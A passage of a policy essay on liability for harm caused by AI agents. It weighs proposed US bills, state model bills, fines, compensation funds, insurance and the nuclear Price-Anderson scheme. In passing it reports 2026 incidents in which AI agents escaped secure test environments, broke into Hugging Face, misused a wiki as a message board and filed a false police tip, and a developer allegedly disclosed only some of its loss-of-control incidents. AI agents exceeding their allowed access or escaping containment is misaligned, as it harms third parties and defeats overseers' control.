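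One reply is to keep some safety work out of court. US federal courts already bar claimants from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. Congress went further for hospitals in 2005, giving them a legal privilege to keep certain analyses of medical errors out of most lawsuits if they share those analyses with specialist safety organisations. A similar privilege could cover a developer's analysis of its agent's mistakes. Companies might abuse it by labelling embarrassing documents as safety research. The hospital law reduces this risk by leaving the original medical records available to patients, and an AI law could likewise keep an agent's logs available to claimants.

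Another reply is mandatory reporting, which bars developers from hiding known incidents but can't reveal a risk that nobody looked for. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that did not take reasonable steps to discover a harm, or did not hire competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors of such a company could be personally liable.

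A lighter burden of proof could also help. If a jury can infer carelessness from an agent's malfunction, a developer with no test results has little to show in its defence, so it gains less from not knowing the risks. But claimants would also have less reason to investigate the company's internal conduct. Families suing OpenAI, for instance, have alleged that it squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product. Ramakrishnan thinks claimants will keep looking for evidence of such conduct because it can increase their damages, which seems right.

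He doubts that any of these changes would be enough without regulators or independent experts who can check what developers are doing. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, instead proposes protecting developers from tort claims over users' misuse of their models if they volunteer for oversight by government-approved private bodies. The overseers could look at a company's research and internal systems as a whole, so they might catch risks that would not come out in a lawsuit. But the protection would cover misuse by users, so a developer might still hesitate to look for things its agents do wrong by themselves.

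### Customers, staff and investors

Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the bad publicity from lawsuits deters companies more than the damages do.

Whether liability for some harms protects people from the others probably depends on who the victims are. Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott found in 1993 that a company's share price usually fell when news of its fraud came out, by far more than the legal penalties could explain, presumably because the people it dealt with stopped trusting it. In 2005 they and Eric Wehrly found that when the offense was pollution, the fall roughly matched the legal penalties. Pollution mostly harms strangers to the company, and many of the people AI agents harm are likewise strangers to the developer.

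Even customers often stay with a company after its product fails. In the quarter after its faulty update crashed millions of computers, CrowdStrike reported that it had kept 97% of its business with existing customers, partly by offering them extra products and better terms.

Staff can demand more, since a few hundred researchers would be hard to replace. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which asked the US government to support ways of slowing automated AI development. Researchers can also leave for a rival. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on aligning very capable AI, resigned in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and went to Anthropic.

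Investors could push developers toward safeguards or away from them, since a scandal or an expensive safeguard can lower a company's value. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic are heading for the stock market.

### The two pauses

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that the company's unreleased Astra model might have "Critical" hacking abilities. Its safety policy had committed it to pausing in that case, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A voluntary policy can therefore affect what a company does, but the company can also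 change it, and OpenAI was already rewriting this one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Despite the improvements, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, saying that its agents had once more escaped from a secure test environment (Kahn (2026), *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). In October it announced that it would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training (Campbell (2026), *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

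Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for its delay. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. Axios reports that Anthropic had argued in August that its safeguards already prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

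These decisions are fairly good evidence that developers will accept some costs to prevent harm they might never have to pay for. The nonprofit LASST sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach nine days after the September pause began, so the lawsuit did not cause the pause, though OpenAI may well have expected to be sued. Anthropic had no incident to be sued over. But the companies' stated reasons don't show how much each was influenced by concerns about its staff, its reputation or possible new laws.

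Anthropic's delay also required only a modest sacrifice. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A company that stops for much longer risks losing customers to rivals that carry on.

These pressures also divert developers' attention from less alarming harms. Both companies were responding to the danger that powerful models would escape, attack computers or be misused, which frightens governments and the public. An agent that adds $4 to each of millions of orders is much less likely to worry anyone at the developer, and the customers may have no practical way to sue. Those customers depend mostly on incidental protection from work that the developer did for some other reason.

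## Which gaps would the proposed liability laws close?

Of the liability bills before the US Congress, the AI LEAD Act would close the most gaps, because it counts financial, reputational and emotional injury as harm. Most other proposals cover only hacking or catastrophes, or make it easier to prove claims for losses the law already compensates. None would do much to close the gap for damage to public knowledge. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, and any it doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

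### The administration and the Senate hearing

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new safety rules. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, but it did not specify a penalty.

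Existing law gives many victims no grounds to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil said an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being legally responsible (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, disagrees with the White House. At a hearing he chaired on 30 September, he argued that a company should be responsible if it recklessly makes an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that other Republicans at the hearing worried more about falling behind China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. Paul Ohm, a law professor, testified that state tort law is flexible enough to apply to AI, but that hacking laws may fail because they require proof of intent. He urged Congress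 to make developers strictly liable.

The day before, AI executives had signed a safety commitment at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding", but a moral obligation does not help a victim in court.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would let people sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable for selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous system. Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the bill, *S. 2937*, on 29 September 2025, and it is before the Judiciary Committee.

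Its definition of harm is unusually broad. Besides physical injury and property damage, it includes "financial or reputational injury", emotional distress, and distortion of a person's behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The consumer defrauded by a carelessly built sales agent would therefore have a claim, even though nobody at the developer meant to cheat her. So would the child distressed by a sexualised chatbot. A user whose agent quietly made her more hostile to a political party could at least argue that it had distorted her behaviour.

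Businesses might not benefit as much. The bill allows lawsuits by the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. American courts usually read "individual" to mean a human being, so Hugging Face and the hotels that lost bookings might have no claim under the Act. This could be a drafting mistake, since the bill refers elsewhere to harm to businesses, and it would be easy to correct.

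The self-employed electrician whom a marketing firm's agent listed as closed is an individual, but he might struggle to find the right defendant. A deployer is normally liable only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. If the marketing firm merely gave the agent careless instructions, he would have to show that the developer had designed the agent badly. Sensibly, a deployer is also liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

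It is also uncertain whether the bill would cover agents that a company is still testing. Its test is whether the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI had not sold or distributed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A court might still allow a claim for careless design, because the bill's definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own use.

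The bill would help customers a good deal by making contract terms unenforceable if they waive a right or unreasonably limit liability. The wholesaler with a $400,000 loss could ask a court to disregard the $6,000 cap in its contract, and the 20 million shoppers overcharged by $4 could try to bring a class action even though they agreed not to. But the bill doesn't mention arbitration, and the Supreme Court expects Congress to be clear when it overrides arbitration law.

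The AI LEAD Act would apply even to harm that happened before Congress passed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. That would compensate some victims of the 2026 incidents, but it can't change how careful developers were at the time.

### The hacking bill and the CLAIM Act

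Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the day before the hearing. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had introduced it. The bill would make both developers and the people who run agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking.

The proposal's effect would depend on its standard of care. According to Roll Call, Hawley said it would cover reckless design and reckless deployment, but Stanciuc describes liability for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Hugging Face would have a good argument under either standard, because OpenAI's staff had seen several alerts before they resumed the tests.

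The bill would close one of the clearest gaps in the law if it lets victims recover the cost of responding to a break-in, as the current hacking statute does. Its criminal penalties could also apply to near misses like the Medicare breach. The bill would not help the hotels if an agent overloaded a booking service without hacking it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October but has not yet formally introduced it. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

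Strict liability doesn't by itself change which losses the law compensates, so if the final bill covered only injury and property damage, the hotels would still receive nothing.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Another Senate proposal, the RISE Act, would instead protect some developers from lawsuits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors use their AI, except in cases such as fraud. A patient would then have to rely on a claim against the doctor, who may have had no way to detect the error.

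### Model bills for the states

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. Both cover only the most powerful AI models, and both bar developers from arguing in their defense that the model acted on its own.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would classify these models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A victim could recover the full loss from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct contributed to it. The bill also treats a model's harmful output as part of the product, so a forager poisoned by an agent's advice would have a much stronger claim than the readers of the mushroom encyclopedia did.

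But the bill leaves the definition of harm to each state's product liability law, which generally excludes pure economic loss, so the hotels would again recover nothing.

The proposal's rules on evidence might do more for alignment than its rules on who pays. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years. If a developer couldn't produce these records, a court could assume they would have counted against it. Courts would also consider whether the developer had tested the model properly. A developer would therefore gain less by avoiding tests that might reveal a danger.

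The second bill, Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make developers strictly liable if a model:

- kills at least 100 people
- seriously injures at least 500
- significantly disrupts critical infrastructure
- does at least $1 billion of property damage

The harm could come from one event or build up over any 12-month period, so a model that caused two deaths a week would reach the threshold within a year. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and a state attorney general could seek penalties. Deployers and users would be exempt. A developer that lets anyone download a model would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

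The 100-death threshold creates an odd incentive just below it. If a model causes 99 deaths, the victims' families still have to prove carelessness or a defect, but at 100 deaths none of them do. The bill's drafters presumably accepted this to avoid burdening developers over ordinary accidents.

Courts could reach a similar result without a new statute. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI poses a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, and that the old rule on ultrahazardous activities such as blasting suits it well. But that rule normally covers only physical harm to people and property, so unless courts extended it, Hugging Face still could not recover the cost of its investigation.

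### The directive Europe withdrew

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped people sue for carelessness. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some circumstances would have presumed that a company's carelessness had caused what the system did.

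Unlike the new Product Liability Directive, the proposed AI Liability Directive would have been open to businesses and had no list of compensable harms, so national law would have continued to decide which losses count. A French hotel could have used the directive to prove a claim for lost bookings, but a German hotel could not, because German law would have given it no claim for that loss.

### Punitive damages for catastrophes that didn't happen

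Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of disasters too large for any lawsuit to compensate. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he calls such harms "practically non-compensable". They include human extinction, the collapse of the legal system, and any harm that would cost more than a company and its insurers could pay, such as a million deaths. Under his plan, courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of such a disaster, so developers would pay before it happens.

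Suppose an agent does $2 million of damage to a hospital's equipment. Evidence at the trial shows that one in 1,000 accidents of this kind would turn into a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and that the developer could pay at most $100 billion. The court would add the expected harm that nobody could ever collect:

0.001 × ($1 trillion − $100 billion) = $900 million

Across 1,000 such accidents, the developer would pay about $900 billion in punitive damages, plus $100 billion when the catastrophe came, which together match the $1 trillion of harm. If better alignment made a catastrophe ten times less likely, the punitive damages would fall to $90 million per accident. Unlike ordinary damages, the plan therefore gives developers a reason to prevent harm too large for them to pay for.

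The US Constitution is a serious obstacle to Weil's plan. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards should reach ten times the compensation. Nine times $2 million in compensation is $18 million, or 2% of what the plan requires. Weil's supporters can cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case, and nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would fall into that group.

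One reply is that the $900 million is a charge for risk rather than a punishment. This makes economic sense, but courts might well reject it. Many states also allow punitive damages only for malice or something close to it. A legislature could change that rule, but it could not remove the constitutional limit.

Courts would also have to estimate the odds. If the true chance is one in 10,000 and the jury believes it is one in 1,000, the developer pays $810 million too much. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends the same exercise for severe AI risks. The exercise would probably be more useful for estimating the $1 trillion loss than the one in 1,000 chance, since there is no long record of AI accidents. Still, a rough estimate may be better than the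 present system, which in effect treats the uncollectable harm as zero.

For the gaps discussed here, the plan's biggest weakness is that it works only when a victim can already sue. If the agent had gained the same control of the hospital's equipment but damaged nothing, the risk would have been the same, but the developer would owe nothing instead of $902 million. Many of the most informative warnings are near misses of this kind. The plan would work better alongside a law like the AI LEAD Act, which would let more victims bring the first claim.

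### What each proposal would cover

The table shows how much each proposal would help with each kind of harm. "Open" means the answer depends on how the final bill defines harm.

| Proposal | Pure economic loss | Dignitary harm | Epistemic harm | Diffuse harm | No identifiable victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Yes for individuals, doubtful for companies | Yes | Only offensive distortion of behaviour | Partly, through class actions and state lawsuits | No |
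| AI Agent Accountability Act | Only from hacking | Perhaps, if hackers expose private data | No | Little | Criminal penalties for some near misses |
| CLAIM Act draft | Open | Open | Open | Open | No |
| Model product liability bill | Mostly no | Mostly no | Only if it leads to injury or damage | Little | No |
| Model catastrophic harm bill | Perhaps, if infrastructure fails | No | No | Only above the threshold | No |
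| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Where national law allows | Where national law allows | No | Partly, through consumer bodies | No |
| Weil's punitive damages | No new claims | No new claims | No new claims | No new claims | Yes, if an actual victim also sues |

### The case against wider liability

Some critics think it is too early for these laws. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, argues that norms for AI are still forming, and that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage. Weil replies in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that blocking state law, as Frazier recommended, would leave a legal vacuum. Frazier's worry about small companies applies more to the AI LEAD Act than to the model bill on catastrophes, which makes only the developers of the most powerful models liable. The AI LEAD Act has no minimum company size, and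 its definition of AI is so wide that it might include a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

The Act also removes the usual limit on claims for financial loss without replacing it. If a careless design takes a booking service offline, every self-employed cleaner and taxi driver who lost work could try to sue. Judges would probably reject the more remote claims by finding that the design was not a close enough cause, but that would mean drawing the same arbitrary lines that the California court refused to draw after the gas leak.

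Dean Ball is more sympathetic to supporters of AI liability than most critics are. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he compares them to earlier generations of tort reformers, who believed they were doing good. He grants that today's supporters "have a point", since individuals and small businesses without technical expertise should perhaps not bear every risk. But he thinks tort law has shortcomings as a way to govern AI while the technology is changing so fast, and he prefers certification by private bodies. The legal protection he would offer certified developers covers only misuse by customers, so a legislature could adopt it and still make developers pay when an agent does something its user never asked for.

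Ramakrishnan objects that AI may bring large benefits that its developers can't charge for, so making them pay for all the harm could stop them from releasing useful systems. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, argues instead that, with AI, developers and their customers capture most of the benefits while third parties bear most of the risk.

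Ramakrishnan's argument about benefits that developers don't capture works only when those benefits go to people who neither make nor buy the agent, such as patients who are cured because it speeds up basic research. Suppose an agent costs $20 a month and is worth $50 to its user. If liability raises the price to $30, she will still buy it, so her gain is not a reason to leave victims uncompensated. Even when the benefits go to others, a government could subsidise the research instead of leaving the agent's victims uncompensated, though Ramakrishnan could fairly reply that governments often fail to provide such subsidies.

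Liability can apply to foreign developers too, which weakens the senators' concern about China. The AI LEAD Act would make foreign developers easier to sue by requiring them to appoint someone in the United States to accept legal papers. If a developer could not be made to pay, deployers would have to. But the Act would not affect Chinese companies' sales in other countries, where they might gain an advantage over American rivals.

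Others accept wider liability but doubt that it should be the main way to control AI. Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate the most advanced systems. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. He accepts that liability alone can't make companies provide public goods, such as safety research that every developer can use. As long as Congress doesn't regulate the most advanced systems, both sides have reason to want tort law to cover more of the harm.

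## What can fines, funds and insurance do that damages cannot?

A fine can deter a developer from causing harm that nobody could sue over, and a fund or an insurance policy can pay a victim who has no claim against anyone. Few tools both deter developers and compensate victims. Fines usually go to the government, and a victim's own insurance can pay for a loss without costing the developer anything. The new American fines for AI developers are also too small to deter the largest companies.

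### When does regulation work better than liability?

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares letting victims sue after an accident with having a regulator set safety rules in advance. He thinks the choice depends on four things:

- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for the harm
- whether victims would sue
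- what each system costs to run

Liability works well when the company understands the risk best, because it can then choose its own precautions. Liability can also be cheaper than regulation, since nobody pays for lawyers until something goes wrong, while a regulator has to inspect safe companies too. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it caused or nobody would sue.

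The table applies these tests to harm from agents.

| Kind of harm | Who knows most about the risk? | Could the developer pay? | Would victims sue? | What would cost less to run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure economic loss | Developer | Usually | Yes, if the law let them | Lawsuits, if large losses are rare |
| Dignitary harm | Developer, since victims may never hear of a leak | Usually | Sometimes | Lawsuits for a few serious cases, a regulator for mass leaks |
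| Epistemic harm | Nobody knows much | Usually | No | A regulator, if the rule is narrow |
| Diffuse harm | The company with the transaction records | Usually | Rarely | A regulator, since one case replaces millions |
| Harm with no identifiable victim | Developer | Yes for a near miss, no for a catastrophe | No | A regulator, though inspections cost money even when nothing goes wrong |

For pure economic loss, the tests mostly favor liability, so the simplest reform is to let more victims sue. For diffuse harm and near misses, they favor regulation, except that a regulator knows much less about an agent than its developer does. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell) finds that using both together is generally better than using either alone. For agents, this probably means that a regulator enforces easily checked rules, such as keeping logs and isolating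 test agents from the internet, while liability covers harder questions of judgement.

### Fines and reporting duties

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to the law's text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

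Earlier versions of these laws set higher maximum fines. California's maximum was originally $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have linked fines to the cost of computing power (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*), but the governor vetoed it.

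The table shows the maximum fines for a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year, which is realistic for the largest AI companies.

| Law | Maximum fine | Amount for this developer | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.0025% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million | 0.0075% |
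| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $300 million, if the computing cost $1 billion | 0.75% |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion | 3% |

The developer takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Suppose it discovers a reportable incident and expects to lose $5 million of business if it tells anyone. A $1 million fine would not make reporting worthwhile even if the state were certain to find out. Under the EU law, a 1% chance of the maximum fine would cost the developer $12 million on average, so it should report. (Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the real difference is smaller.)

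California decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. After the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

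Neither state's law provides compensation for victims. Only the attorney general can collect the fines, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) expressly gives no one else the right to sue over violations. Both states also exempt incident reports from their public records laws. This may make developers more willing to report, but it means the owner of a damaged website might never learn whose agents were responsible.

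Older consumer laws can produce much larger penalties. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

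If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for two defendants, the maximum penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for every customer misled about safety, and each defendant had misled a million, the maximum would be $5 billion. California courts have sometimes counted violations in ways that produce large penalties. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, based on more than 200,000 violations at $1,250 each.

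### Giving up the profits

A court can also make a company give up what it gained. Restitution returns money to the people it came from, while disgorgement takes the company's profits even if they came from somebody else. Bonta's lawsuit asks for both.

This works best when the company's gain equals the victims' loss, as when shopping agents overcharge 20 million customers by $4 each. The closest large precedent is Amazon's 2025 agreement to pay $2.5 billion to settle allegations that it enrolled people in Prime without their consent. The settlement set aside $1.5 billion for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. Many would get up to $51 automatically, an amount few of them would have sued over. The other $1 billion was a penalty paid to the government.

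The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought that case, cannot always get refunds. In *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the provision the agency had relied on most did not let courts order companies to return money. To get refunds, the FTC now generally has to show that the company broke a specific rule or statute, or go through a slower administrative procedure.

The FTC can sometimes make a company delete a model. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos without properly asking them. The users received no money, but the company lost the models. The threat of a similar order could deter a developer from training agents on private files it had no right to use.

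Victims can also sue for unjust enrichment, a gain that the defendant made at their expense and should not keep. In *Olwell v. Nye & Nissen* (1946), an egg company secretly used a neighbour's stored egg-washing machine about once a week for three years. The owner had not missed the machine, but Washington's supreme court let him recover money for what the company had saved in wages.

The operator of DseWiki could make the same argument about the agents that used the site as a message board. But OpenAI could have run its own message board for a few dollars, so the operator would probably recover less than the clean-up cost. The hotels that lost $2 million in an outage would do no better, since their money went to rival hotels rather than to the travel company whose agent caused the outage.

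Giving up profits is a weak deterrent by itself, because a company that is caught ends up no worse off than if it had behaved. If the company behind the shopping agents has a 50% chance of being caught, it still expects to keep $40 million of the $80 million. Shavell recommends dividing the harm by the probability of liability, so the company would pay $80 million / 0.5 = $160 million. This doesn't work for harm that never leads to a successful claim, since no payment is large enough to make up for a probability of zero.

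### Compensation funds

A compensation fund collects money from an industry and pays victims who would struggle to win a lawsuit. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes such funds for AI, modelled on the schemes that protect customers when a bank fails. The funds would pay when the harm was unforeseeable, or when a lawsuit would be too expensive or complicated. The AI industry would provide at least part of the money.

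The US vaccine injury programme shows how a compensation fund can work. Congress set it up in the 1980s, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease it prevents, pays for the fund. People with certain injuries can claim without proving that anyone was careless, and they have received more than $5 billion in total. In return, Congress restricted lawsuits against the manufacturers.

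The tax is the same however safe the manufacturer's vaccine is, so it gives the manufacturer no reason to improve. A levy on AI developers would need to depend on risk. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, argues that a tax should only make up for the harm that escapes lawsuits, because liability otherwise gives better incentives. If H is now the total harm expected from a developer's agents each year, and r is the share of it that victims recover, then

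levy = (1 − r) × H

Suppose the harm H is $100 million and the share r that damages cover is 0.2. The developer pays $20 million in damages and an $80 million levy. If it halves the harm through better alignment, it pays $10 million in damages and a $40 million levy, so it saves $50 million, the full reduction in harm. With a flat levy of $80 million, it would save only $10 million.

Estimating H is the hard part. A government could start with something it can measure, such as how often each developer's agents ignore websites' access limits, but developers would then concentrate on improving whatever it measured. Collecting the money would be easier, since the RAISE Act already lets New York charge large developers for the cost of administering the law.

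A fund could help most when nobody knows whose agent was responsible. The US oil spill fund, financed largely by a tax on each barrel, can pay for the clean-up when nobody can identify the spiller. If the government later finds the spiller, it can recover the money. An AI fund could pay the operator of a vandalised wiki €1,000 for the clean-up without waiting for anyone to trace the agents.

For diffuse harm, the fund would have to pay out without asking every victim to apply. If each application cost $10 to check, the fund would spend $200 million checking 20 million of them to distribute $80 million. Refunding customers' cards automatically, using the company's records, would be better. When agents spoil a reference site, no reader has a loss that the fund could sensibly value, so it could give the site a grant for repairs instead. Someone, probably the site's operator or a public trustee,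 would still have to apply for the grant.

### What insurance can and cannot do

Liability insurance pays what its holder legally owes to others, so if a developer owes the hotels nothing, its insurer owes them nothing either. The hotels' own insurance can pay them regardless of who was at fault, if it covers that kind of outage. But their insurer usually has no better claim against the developer than they had, so the developer still pays nothing.

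Insurance is a cheaper way to compensate people than liability. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs at least a dollar to run for every dollar that victims receive. He concludes that if compensation were the only goal, it would be better to abolish liability and rely on insurance. Liability is therefore worth its cost only if it also makes companies more careful.

Liability insurance can preserve that incentive if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. In the earlier example of an accident that would cost $1 billion, alignment work costing $23 million reduces the chance of the accident from 10% to 1%. If the developer is liable for the whole loss, a fair premium falls from $100 million to $10 million, so the work saves more than it costs. If the developer would owe only a fifth of the loss, the premium falls from $20 million to $2 million, which is less than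 enough to cover the work. Insurance can't correct a gap in the law, because an insurer charges only for losses it might have to pay.

Many insurers are also reluctant to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. One version removes cover for physical injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms.

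A major reason for caution is that many claims could arrive at once. An insurer can afford to cover 10,000 restaurants because they rarely burn down at the same time, but Weil and colleagues point out that a failure in one AI model could affect many of the applications built on it.

Insurance exclusions for AI can leave a victim with a good claim that nobody can pay. If a small firm's agent defames a competitor and the firm's policy excludes AI, the firm may go bankrupt before the competitor receives much. But a firm without cover has a stronger reason to supervise its agent, at least until the possible damages exceed its assets. Some specialist insurers sell cover for AI errors, and they often test a system before insuring it.

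Weil and colleagues favour compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, like the insurance drivers need. Trout would require it for developers' liability for catastrophes. He expects insurers to pool their money and then inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules, because each avoided catastrophe would save money for the whole pool. Nuclear insurers already inspect plants. The nuclear industry also has its own safety institute, which once took warnings that a power company's managers had ignored to the company's board, and the chief executive lost his job.

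### The nuclear scheme

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the model for Trout's proposal. It combines insurance, a shared industry fund and a limit on liability, and pays for a nuclear accident in layers. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the amounts:

- The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million.
- The owners of all 95 covered reactors, including those with no connection to the accident, then pay up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total.
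- A 5% surcharge can raise the overall total to about $16.3 billion.
- Congress decides whether to pay for anything more.

After a severe release of radiation, plant owners must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

The only large test of US nuclear insurance so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers immediately gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families returned what they had not spent. Insurers also paid the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses. They paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs. Many of these people had lost only money, and ordinary negligence law would probably not have covered that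 loss.

The scheme is much better at paying victims than at deterring carelessness. If an accident at a company's only reactor cost $15.5 billion, the company would pay about $158 million, or 1%, the same as every other owner with one reactor, though it would also lose an expensive power plant. The strongest pressure to be careful comes from the commission, which can refuse a licence or shut a plant down.

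Critics call the liability cap a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, and Congress would decide whether victims received the rest. Payments could also be slow, because each reactor's owner pays at most $24.7 million a year into the shared layer.

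Some of this would transfer well to AI. A scheme could pay victims quickly without proof of fault and cover lost income as well as injury. It could also provide cover that ordinary policies exclude. American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but victims of those accidents can claim compensation under the Price-Anderson Act. There is no such substitute for the cover removed by the new AI exclusions.

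The shared layer would be harder to copy because there are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors. If five developers had to provide $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, which the largest could probably pay. If they had to provide $200 billion, each would owe $40 billion. Trout thinks raising the cap above roughly $200 billion would achieve little. AI developers also compete for the same customers, so they have more reason than power companies to keep safety methods secret and to object to paying for a rival's accident.

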